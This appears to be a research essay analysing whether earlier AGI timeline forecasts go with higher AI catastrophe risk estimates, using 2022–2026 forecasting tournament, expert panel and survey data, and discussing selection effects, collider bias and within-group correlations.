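Worry about AI catastrophe may lead people to expect AGI sooner. Worried people may read more about AI progress and meet more people who think AGI is close. They may also find early dates attractive because they make the problem urgent. But there is no obvious reason for worry to make AGI itself arrive sooner. If anything, widespread worry should delay it by leading governments to regulate.

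If worry made people expect faster progress in general, worried forecasters should also have predicted faster progress over the next few years. In the 2022 tournament they mostly did not. The tournament report found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the most and least worried forecasters on 45 shorter-run indicators, as quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger and colleagues similarly found that strong proponents of AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

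This makes a general bias towards fast progress unlikely, but it does not rule out an influence on AGI dates, most of which were decades away in 2022. Karger and colleagues think that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when the results can't embarrass them later. A forecast for 2050 gives them far more room to do that than a forecast for 2024.

### A worldview or a social circle behind both beliefs

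A single worldview could lead someone both to expect advanced AI early and to rate its risks as high. Field found that experts' opinions formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

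The date of AGI is not clearly part of either cluster. Field's timeline question was about when people wanted AGI to be built, and those with the tool view wanted it sooner. The statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" correlates strongly with other opinions in the survey, but it combines distance with worry. Opinions on whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI are a better clue. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on the five-point scale and academics 2.40. Someone who thinks existing methods are enough has a reason to expect AGI soon. They also have a reason to worry if they think nobody knows how to make the resulting systems safe.

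Forecasters also differ in whether they start from how often comparable events have happened or from the details of the case. No machine has replaced most human labour or wiped out humanity, so starting from past frequencies tends to give both late dates and low risk estimates. One commenter on the tournament results thought this difference, rather than timelines, was at the centre of the dispute about AI risk.

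The two groups in the tournament also moved in different social circles. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can.

Contact with such a circle can change people's risk estimates, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of AI risk after one event at Harvard, and none lowered it. The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. The attendees had chosen to come, however, and 96% of those who answered both surveys agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. Field's participants read a short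 text, and their views barely changed. Neither study measured the effect of working for years with colleagues who share a view, which is the influence most likely to matter in a professional field.

Among AI researchers, professional standing may be connected with both beliefs. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of interviews with AI researchers, reports that top researchers were more sympathetic to risk arguments and had earlier timelines. Those who thought the arguments invalid had a lower average h-index, which measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. The most successful researchers may see more of what AI can do, or they may spend more time with people who talk about risk.

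If nearly all safety researchers hold the agent view, it would mainly explain how their field differs from other groups. General pessimism probably varies from person to person even in a group that agrees about AI, so it should produce a correlation both between groups and within them.

### The general factor of doom

Heninger (2022) suggested in *Against a General Factor of Doom* that people may decide how bad the future looks and then answer every specific question to match. He had been reading a survey of climate experts in which those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering, which includes deliberately cooling the planet. He thought this was backwards, because people who expect existing efforts to fail should be more interested in alternatives. A general feeling of doom would explain the result, because it would make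 people pessimistic about the damage, current efforts and geoengineering alike.

Heninger suspected something similar in AI safety. He listed nine questions, including how soon AGI will arrive, how fast AI will improve after that, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to design and enforce good rules for AI research. He thought some pairs of answers should be related, but that it would be surprising if all nine were. He wanted people to answer each question separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the probability of doom.

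Heninger's climate example has another explanation. A commenter on his essay suggested that the experts already preferred cutting emissions and saw geoengineering as a competing solution. If so, they could have rejected geoengineering without being pessimistic in general.

Kokotajlo objected that timelines, risk estimates and views about takeoff (the speed at which AI improves once it is roughly as capable as people) "really should be heavily correlated", and he was surprised that people's views were not more correlated. Early AGI and a fast takeoff both leave less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes.

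Researchers disagree about whether early AGI is more likely to come with a slow takeoff or a fast one. According to Heninger, the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to think that early AGI goes with a slower takeoff. In a slow takeoff, AI that is not yet fully general speeds up research for years, so AGI arrives sooner. Kokotajlo accepted that effect but thought another one outweighs it. He argued that if AGI is hard to build, it will arrive late and after gradual progress, whereas if it is easy, it will arrive soon and suddenly. On his view, early AGI therefore tends to come with a fast takeoff, which makes it more dangerous.

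Richard Korzekwa replied that some pessimistic beliefs do have a common source. Someone who thinks that current research will tip into AGI with little warning has reason to expect it early, to expect a fast takeoff and to think alignment is hard. He then named four beliefs that people in the same camp often hold, and which do not obviously follow:

- Small AI disasters will not improve anyone's behaviour at all.
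- Somebody will pour resources into AGI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, built for limited tasks, makes no strategic difference.
- Computing power will almost certainly keep getting cheaper at about the same rate.

Kokotajlo basically agreed that these four should be only mildly correlated with timelines and takeoff. He also agreed that measuring the actual correlations would be a way to find out how much of a general doom factor people have.

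#### Testing the two accounts

Heninger's account predicts correlations even between questions with no sensible connection, while Kokotajlo's predicts them mainly where one answer is a reason for another. Heninger looked quickly at a few pairs of questions in a survey of machine learning researchers and saw no obvious correlation, but he doubted that this was much evidence about safety researchers.

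The 2022 tournament provides a better test because it covered several kinds of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Some of this makes sense, since AI could help someone design a dangerous virus, but it can hardly cause an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) reports that the third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that such a natural event would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% among the least worried third.

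A fourteenfold difference on an unrelated question is good evidence for something like Heninger's factor. Clancy suspects that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to make a career of studying them. He sees no reason why overly optimistic people would enter forecasting tournaments and do well, and thinks superforecasters would have learned from their mistakes.

The factor might partly be how people express small probabilities, rather than a mood. Some people hesitate to write anything below 0.1%, while others are comfortable with 0.01%. A reader of the tournament report said that in a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that they expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but this habit could easily produce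 a difference of 0.13 percentage points.

There is also some evidence on temperament. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 125 alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. AE Studio suggests that this sensitivity may help draw people to the field. But it did not compare them with other AI researchers, so the result cannot show that temperament separates worried specialists from unworried ones.

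None of this shows that pessimism affects timelines. Pessimism would do so only for people who regard early AGI as bad news. Optimism might lead an enthusiast who expects AGI to cure diseases to predict both an early date and a low risk. In a group with both kinds of people, the two effects could cancel out.

A forecast about asteroids could serve as a measure of pessimism in a more direct test. If T is a person's AGI year, R their AI risk estimate and P their asteroid forecast, the correlation between T and R with P held fixed is:

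(r(TR) − r(TP) × r(RP)) / √((1 − r(TP)²)(1 − r(RP)²))

For the safety leaders, r(TR) is −0.25. If pessimism correlated at −0.5 with AGI years and at 0.5 with risk estimates, the formula would give zero, and pessimism could account for the whole relation. If those correlations were −0.1 and 0.4, the formula would give −0.23, and pessimism would explain almost none of it. But an asteroid forecast is a noisy measure of pessimism, so holding it fixed would remove only part of pessimism's influence.

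### Who joins the group

People do not join the AI safety field at random, and this can hide a real link between timelines and risk estimates. Suppose a population has four equally common types of people. Their conditional risk is unrelated to their timeline, and each type's risk estimate is its probability of AGI by 2100 multiplied by its conditional risk.

| Type | P(AGI by 2100) | Conditional risk | Risk estimate |
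|---|---|---|---|
| Early timeline, high conditional risk | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Early timeline, low conditional risk | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Late timeline, high conditional risk | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Late timeline, low conditional risk | 60% | 10% | 6% |

In the whole population, people with early timelines put the risk at 18% on average, and people with late timelines put it at 12%. The six-point difference comes entirely from the horizon route.

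Now suppose that everyone joins the safety field except people with a late timeline and a low conditional risk, who see no reason to. Every member with a late timeline then gives a high conditional risk, but only half of those with early timelines do. Late timelines and high conditional risk, which were unrelated in the population, now correlate at 0.5 within the field. The average risk estimate is 18% in both timeline groups, so members' timelines no longer predict their risk estimates. Yet if any member with an early timeline lowered their probability of AGI from 90% to 60%, their risk estimate would still fall by a third.

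The same selection exaggerates the contrast between groups. On average, members of the field give AGI an 80% chance and put the risk at 18%, while outsiders give 60% and 6%. Between the groups, a 20-point difference in the probability of AGI goes with a 12-point difference in risk. In the whole population, a 30-point difference goes with only a 6-point difference in risk. The relation therefore looks three times as steep between the groups as it is in the whole population, and it looks flat inside the field.

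Selection could produce the difference between groups even without a causal link between the two beliefs. If timelines and risk estimates were unrelated in the population, and a field attracted everyone except unworried people with late timelines, its members would still have earlier timelines and higher risk estimates, on average, than people outside it.

Selection of this kind probably affected the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. One commenter on the survey argued that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become safety leaders, and that people worried about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend an event about existential risk. Another said that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one set of views. One of the organisers accepted this as fair for such an event, but others replied that the set left out several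 schools of thought also concerned with existential risk.

People can also drop out after joining. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas, including an AI catastrophe. If so, the remaining experts would be more worried than their profession as a whole.

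### When to compare people within the same group

Comparing people within one group can help separate the effect of timelines from the effects of everything else that differs between groups. Whether this works depends on how people became members.

Comparing people within a group works best when membership shapes both beliefs. Suppose a student joins a safety group because a friend runs it, and picks up short AI timelines and high estimates of catastrophe risk from the other members. Membership is then a confounder, a common cause of the two beliefs. Comparing her with other members removes the influence of membership, so any remaining correlation must come from something else.

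Comparing people within a group leaves out part of the effect of early timelines when those timelines lead people to join and membership then raises their risk estimates. Suppose an early timeline raises the chance of joining from 10% to 60%, membership adds 10 points to a person's risk estimate, and the early timeline itself adds 2 points directly. The total effect of an early timeline is 2 + 0.5 × 10, or 7 points. A comparison within the group would find only the 2 points, because membership has raised every member's estimate by the same 10 points. The other 5 points count as an effect of timelines if the question is how an early date changes a person's eventual risk estimate, but not if it is whether people treat the date itself as a reason to worry.

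When both beliefs influence who joins a group, holding membership fixed creates a distortion instead of removing one, as with the four types. Statisticians call this collider bias because two causes meet in the variable held fixed.

Any of these histories could produce the same answers in a survey taken on one day. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what people believed before they joined, and how their beliefs changed afterwards compared with those of similar people who did not join.

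## Comparisons between groups

The clearest evidence that groups with earlier timelines are also more worried comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked two groups the same questions about AI's arrival and its dangers over the same period. Williams counts 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other large-scale risks. Hadshar reverses the last two numbers, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI extinction, so Williams's count must be right.

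### How the tournament worked

Participants forecast in four stages. They worked alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, the mixed teams also read another team's arguments. Each team summarized its members' main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good written reasoning.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so for every year after 2030 it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each person gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. Those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately got the highest scores. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at forecasting events. Hadshar notes some evidence of this for short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether it holds for long-range ones.

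In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, were less worried than their group as a whole. The top fifth of AI specialists gave a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%. The specialists' estimate was less than three times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times among all participants. But the top fifth of the specialists was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting each other, and that may only be because they had talked to each other a lot.

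### Few people gave a date

In the tournament, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 and a median extinction risk of 0.38%, while AI specialists gave 2046 and 3%. The dates come from much smaller samples than the risk estimates. According to Hadshar, 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine AI specialists answered the date question, while 88 superforecasters and 29 specialists answered the extinction question. At least 54 superforecasters and 20 specialists, most of those who estimated the risk in each group, therefore gave no date.

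The AI specialists' median is very uncertain because it comes from only nine answers. If the nine were a random sample of their field, a 96% confidence interval for the field's median would run from their second-earliest answer to their second-latest. Adding the experts on other risks raises the number of answers to 23 or 24 and leaves the median at 2046, which is somewhat reassuring. Forecasters were also unsure of their own dates, with a typical 90% range of 2035 to 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for AI specialists. The 14-year gap between the groups is small compared with these ranges.

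When only a few experts answer a question, their median can differ greatly from that of a larger group. The institute asked how likely it was that, by 2100, world output in some year would exceed the previous record by more than 15%. The median was 25% among five AI specialists during the tournament and 5% among 23 specialists in a survey afterwards.

The later survey also asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as the same jump in output. The specialists' median was 15%. An event can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, so if the same 23 people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made people think of a more dramatic future than a plain question about output did.

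### Comparing the gaps at three dates

Tournament participants also gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The risk questions used the same three years, so the difference between groups in timelines can be compared with their difference in risk for each year.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI: superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
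| AGI: AI specialists | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| **Specialists' figure as a multiple** | **9** | **2.2** | **1.2** |
| AI catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe: AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **Specialists' figure as a multiple** | **35** | **6.8** | **5.6** |

If the groups disagreed only about when AGI will arrive, and the danger began when it arrived, the two multiples would be about equal in each column. Both multiples shrink at later dates, so timelines probably account for some of the gap, especially at the earlier dates. For 2100, however, the groups nearly agree about AGI, while the specialists' catastrophe estimate is still 5.6 times the superforecasters'. Raising the superforecasters' probability of AGI from 74.8% to the specialists' 87% would raise their catastrophe estimate only from 2.13% to about 2.5%.

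Dividing the second multiple by the first leaves a factor of three to five at every date, which would have to come from disagreement about how dangerous AGI is. The calculation is rough because it uses medians and only five AI specialists answered the AGI question.

How much timelines explain the gap between the groups' catastrophe forecasts also depends on which kind of AI people think is dangerous. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance by 2070 of AGI that fully substitutes for human labour, and the median AI specialist gave 20%, a difference too small to explain much. For transformative AI by 2070, the figures were 3.8% and 15%. If only AI that powerful could cause a catastrophe, timelines could explain much more of the gap, although the specialists' answers about transformative AI were inconsistent.

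Specialists also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for dangers that have little to do with AGI. The superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives the nuclear experts' median as 0.55%, which is 7.4 times as high. For extinction from AI, the specialists' median was 7.9 times as high as the superforecasters'. The groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but the similar ratios suggest that specialists may consider extinction from the danger they study several times more likely than generalists do, regardless of their views on AI timelines.

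Participants' written arguments were also mostly about the danger. Hadshar sorts the teams' arguments about AI risk into six disputes. One was whether advanced AI would arrive in time to cause a catastrophe. The others were about how an AI could kill so many people, whether it would have a reason to, whether it would emerge suddenly, whether it would be misaligned, and whether people would give it power. One team reported that its members with early timelines were extrapolating from the latest models, while those with later timelines pointed to about 75 years of AI research in which many optimistic predictions had failed.

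Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 63% chance that an AI could pass a demanding Turing test by 2050. Thirteen of its forecasters put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The group fits the pattern of early dates and high risk estimates, but it doesn't fit the idea that forecasting skill explains superforecasters' late dates and low risk estimates.

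### The timeline gap closes

By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer had later timelines than experts. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected faster progress on a benchmark that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete, made by the evaluation group METR. They expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts.

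The superforecasters' date is 13 years earlier than in 2022, even though the new milestone, outperforming top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, is harder than passing the four tests in the 2022 question. Superforecasters' timelines have therefore almost certainly shortened by more than 13 years, unless the panel recruited superforecasters with unusually short timelines. The experts' date is four years later than in 2022, but the milestone is harder and the panel includes many more kinds of expert, so the later date doesn't show that their timelines have lengthened.

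The wording may make both groups' dates later, because a majority could be slow to agree that AGI has arrived. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, describes an earlier question that asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The institute at first treated the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. But someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and who expects the whole panel to recognise it if it happens, could reasonably forecast a percentage near zero, because the most likely outcome is that nobody chooses "rapid". The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

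Experts and superforecasters also moved closer together when the same people were asked twice about AI's impact, rather than the date of AGI. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast where AI would stand in 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. Individually, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

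Superforecasters may have revised their forecasts more because their earlier ones were further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

### Whether the risk gap has closed too

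The institute asked the panel about catastrophe a few weeks later, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2022 tournament used almost the same definition, and its AI specialists gave 12% by 2100. The difference is not evidence that experts have become less worried, because the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, while the tournament drew heavily on the effective altruism community.

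The institute's summary of that survey gives both groups' medians for only one event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The institute reports that superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic about this, at 70% compared with the experts' 62%. The summary omits the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe, a much larger event. These figures are little guide to either group's views on extinction, because a person can expect AI to cause a deadly power grid failure and still think it will never threaten humanity.

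If superforecasters still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, as they did in 2022, timelines cannot explain the remaining gap with the experts' 5%, because both groups give AGI about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. The groups would differ only in how dangerous they think AGI is. If all the danger comes when AGI arrives, the risk of catastrophe given AGI would be roughly 2.7% for superforecasters and 6.3% for experts.

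Even so, timelines might have contributed to the gap in 2022. Superforecasters could have revised their dates without yet thinking through what the new dates imply for risk. If their risk estimate has instead risen to about 5%, that would be consistent with timelines driving risk estimates, but it would not be proof. Superforecasters could have seen the same impressive AI models and separately concluded that AGI is near and that it is dangerous.

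### Economists

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to report both an AGI date and a probability of catastrophe for economists. There is therefore no good evidence that economists worry less about AI, that they expect it to advance more slowly, or that they worry less because they expect slower progress, though people sometimes claim all three.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed survey, compared economists with people at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, but the questions did not directly cover timelines or catastrophe. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress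 at 61.4%.

That figure can't be converted into an AGI date. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. That is well short of AI that can do most human work. The rapid scenario is closer, but the probability someone gives it for 2030 is little evidence of whether they expect AGI in 2040 or 2090.

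The outcomes in the survey were economic, such as growth, employment and inequality. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%, slightly above official forecasts. Because a median forecast describes a typical future, an economist could expect 2.5% growth and also give a 10% chance of catastrophe.

The survey's respondents forecast the economy under each of the three scenarios as well as overall, so Karger and colleagues could separate disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about what capable AI would do. The second accounted for most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy. Differences between the groups were also small compared with differences within them. The same may be true of catastrophe forecasts, but a belief about how AI affects employment is very different from a belief about whether it could kill everyone.

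Economists on the Forecasting Research Institute's longitudinal panel answer both questions, but the institute's summaries combine their answers with those of the other experts. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This makes it less likely that economists have unusually late timelines, although the panel's early rounds covered AI's progress and effects rather than catastrophe.

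### The groups side by side

The table lists these groups alongside the machine learning researchers and safety leaders. All dates and risk estimates are medians.

| Group and survey year | Date | What the date means | Risk | What the risk means | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2060 | One AI system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests | 0.38%; 2.13% | By 2100, AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive; AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 32–34 for date, 88 for risk |
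| AI specialists, 2022 | 2046 | Same | 3%; 12% | Same | 9 for date, 29–30 for risk |
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | 2047 or 2116 | Unaided machines do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 5% | AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline | 2,778, split between questions |
| Economists, 2025–26 | None | Only the chance of slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | None | None | 69 |
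| Safety leaders, 2026 | 2033 | AI could fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 5% | By 2100, AI kills over 10% of people within five years | At least 264, including the panel's superforecasters |
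| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | Same | None reported | None reported | Included in the 264 |

Five of the seven groups have both a date and a risk estimate. If we use the catastrophe figures for the tournament and the 2047 date for machine learning researchers, groups with earlier dates have risk estimates at least as high as those of groups with later dates. The correlation between date and risk is −0.92, which would pass the usual significance test for five points.

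That correlation depends heavily on how we build the table. It weakens to −0.56 if we replace the machine learning researchers' date of 2047 with their other date, 2116. If we keep 2047 but leave out the safety leaders, who answered their survey before a summit on existential security, it weakens to −0.74. Adding one imaginary group of AI enthusiasts, who expect AGI in 2030 and put the risk at 2%, would weaken the original correlation to −0.44. Medians also hide a lot of disagreement within groups. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of the machine learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

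Most of the groups' forecasts are also not directly comparable. The machine learning researchers and safety leaders included disempowerment in their risk estimates, while the tournament and panel forecast deaths. Only the two groups from the 2022 tournament answered the same questions about date and risk at the same time, and two data points are too few to measure a correlation.

The panel's experts are the best candidate for a third data point, because their catastrophe question was almost the same as the tournament's. Their date and risk estimate both fall between those of the two tournament groups, as we would expect if earlier dates go with higher risk. But three groups could easily fall in that order by chance, and the experts' date is for a different milestone and is conditional on AGI arriving this century.

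The comparisons therefore suggest that in 2022, AI specialists expected advanced AI earlier than superforecasters did and thought it more dangerous. The evidence for the difference in perceived danger is much stronger than for the difference in timelines, because far more specialists gave a risk estimate than a date. There are too few comparable groups to estimate how much risk estimates change with each year of difference in timelines, or to tell whether groups with earlier timelines still gave higher risk estimates in 2026.

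## Correlations among individuals in the same group

Comparing individuals avoids the problem of having few groups. A single survey can supply dozens of data points instead of five, and everyone answers the same questions at about the same time. The evidence is still limited, consisting mainly of one published correlation, one informal look at a survey, and one set of forecasts from which we can calculate a correlation.

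### Safety leaders

The published correlation between timelines and risk estimates is −0.25, among 59 leaders of the AI safety field surveyed in February 2026. They gave their median year for AGI and estimated the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. All 59 were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk, and had agreed to let the organisers share their answers.

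| | AGI year | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2033 | 25% |
| Mean | 2034 | 34% |
| Middle half of answers | 2031–2036 | 14–50% |
| Full range | 2027–2045 | 5–95% |

The leaders agreed much more about when AGI would arrive than about the risk. Nearly three-quarters of them thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2035, but their risk estimates covered almost the whole scale, and nine people gave 70% or more.

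A sample of 59 is too small to measure a weak correlation precisely. If these people were a random sample of safety leaders, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to +0.01, so the true correlation could be moderately strong or zero.

The narrow range of dates also weakens the correlation. Under the standard correction for range restriction, the correlation would be −0.61 if the dates were three times as spread out and the same linear relation held. Correcting the ends of the confidence interval the same way gives −0.85 and +0.02, so the correlation looks stronger but is no more certain.

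#### A steep but uncertain slope

The slope gives a very different impression from the correlation. The dates had a standard deviation of roughly 3.7 years and the risk estimates one of 24.2 percentage points, so:

slope = −0.25 × 24.2 / 3.7 ≈ −1.6 points per year

The correlation is weak, but the difference in risk estimates is substantial. On average, a leader who expected AGI five years earlier than a colleague put the risk about 8 points higher.

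The estimate is very rough. Even if we treat the 3.7 years as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −3.3 to just above zero. The true spread of dates may also be larger, because a few leaders gave years as late as 2045. With a standard deviation of 5 years, the slope would be −1.2.

With that caveat, the slope among the leaders is no flatter than the slope between groups. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave a median date 27 years later than the safety leaders' and a median risk about 23 points lower, a difference of 0.85 points per year. The comparison is loose, since the superforecasters answered four years earlier and were forecasting mass deaths, while the leaders included disempowerment. Still, dates may matter as much among safety leaders as they do between groups, and the individual correlation may be weak only because the leaders' dates are so similar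 and they disagree about risk for so many other reasons.

Starting from the averages of 2034 and 34%, a straight-line fall of 1.6 percentage points per year would reach zero in about 2055. The relation has to flatten before then, so this slope can't describe groups in which many people expect AGI in the second half of the century.

#### What the answers leave out

Some of the scatter comes from different readings of the questions. One leader did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Several said they gave later dates because the definition of AGI included physical work. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, a big change when the middle half of the group's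 dates spans only five years.

A median year also doesn't show how likely a person thinks AGI is by 2100. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Eli Lifland's corresponding years were 2028 and 2165. Both men are known for early timelines, yet both left more than a 10% chance that superintelligence would not arrive this century. Two safety leaders who both answered "2033" could therefore give quite different probabilities of AGI by 2100, and the correlation with median years would not reflect that difference.

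The organisers asked the leaders whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. Leaders who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. This is some indirect evidence that leaders who expected AGI sooner worried more about misalignment, but a leader could think such a takeover likely and still consider other dangers more neglected. One commenter noted that the question was ambiguous, because some people may have assumed a fixed budget while others wanted to expand everything.

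#### Who was invited

Some commenters on the survey objected to who was invited. One thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and compared the process to an echo chamber, saying that the organisers had invited people with similar views, given them memos by central figures to read, and then polled them. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

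Another commenter named several schools of thought outside the summit's main one, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a research group known for its pessimism about AI), PauseAI campaigners, academic machine learning researchers, and people associated with the AI company Anthropic. The commenter was also unhappy that the survey averaged the views of a few real thought leaders with those of many other attendees.

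It is hard to say how inviting these people would have changed the correlation. Unworried academics with late dates would have strengthened it, as would very worried people with early dates. But the commenter described the Anthropic school as more favourable to racing to build AI, and its members may combine early dates with lower risk estimates, which would weaken the correlation. A broader guest list would have increased the range of dates, but the added guests might not have fit the same trend.

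### Machine learning researchers

Machine learning researchers disagree about dates far more than safety leaders do, so a link between timelines and risk should be easier to see among them. Heninger's quick look, which found no obvious correlations, used a 2022 survey of 738 researchers, the predecessor of Grace and colleagues' larger one. He checked three pairs of answers:

- The year by which a respondent saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the probability that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after it arrived.
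- The probability of human-level AI within 20 years, and the probability of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of its arrival.
- The probability of human-level AI within ten years, and the probability of human extinction because people lose control of it.

He gave no coefficients, and only the third pair compares a timeline with a risk estimate. The other two are about how fast AI would change the world once it had matched human abilities.

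Looking at a scatterplot of the answers can rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one. Among 100 people, a correlation of 0.2 would just reach statistical significance, and few people would notice it in the plot. The number of usable answers was probably well below 738. The third pair requires probabilities for fixed dates, which only half the respondents gave, and the organisers put many of the other questions to random subsets of respondents.

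The third pair also leaves out one of the main reasons to expect a correlation. The question about losing control had no deadline, so researchers who expected AI to arrive late had no reason to lower their estimates on the grounds that a catastrophe would come too late to count. If there really is no correlation, the result mainly counts against the idea that researchers with later dates are less worried because they expect more time for safety work.

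Heninger's check makes it unlikely that the safety leaders' slope extends to machine learning researchers. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey. Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every task, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. If the answers were normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 21 years, more than five times the safety leaders'. With the safety leaders' slope and scatter around the line, the correlation would be about −0.8, which would be hard to miss. The researchers Heninger looked at answered a year earlier, but their dates were, if anything, later and no less varied.

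#### Using the open data

Adamczewski has published his code and the 2023 answers, so researchers could replace this informal check with a proper calculation. His results also show two mistakes to avoid.

A few respondents gave enormous answers. The mean time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. An ordinary correlation would depend almost entirely on those few respondents. A rank correlation would avoid this problem because it uses only the order of the answers.

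Researchers should also calculate the correlation separately for each of the two question formats, because mixing them would add a large difference in dates unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

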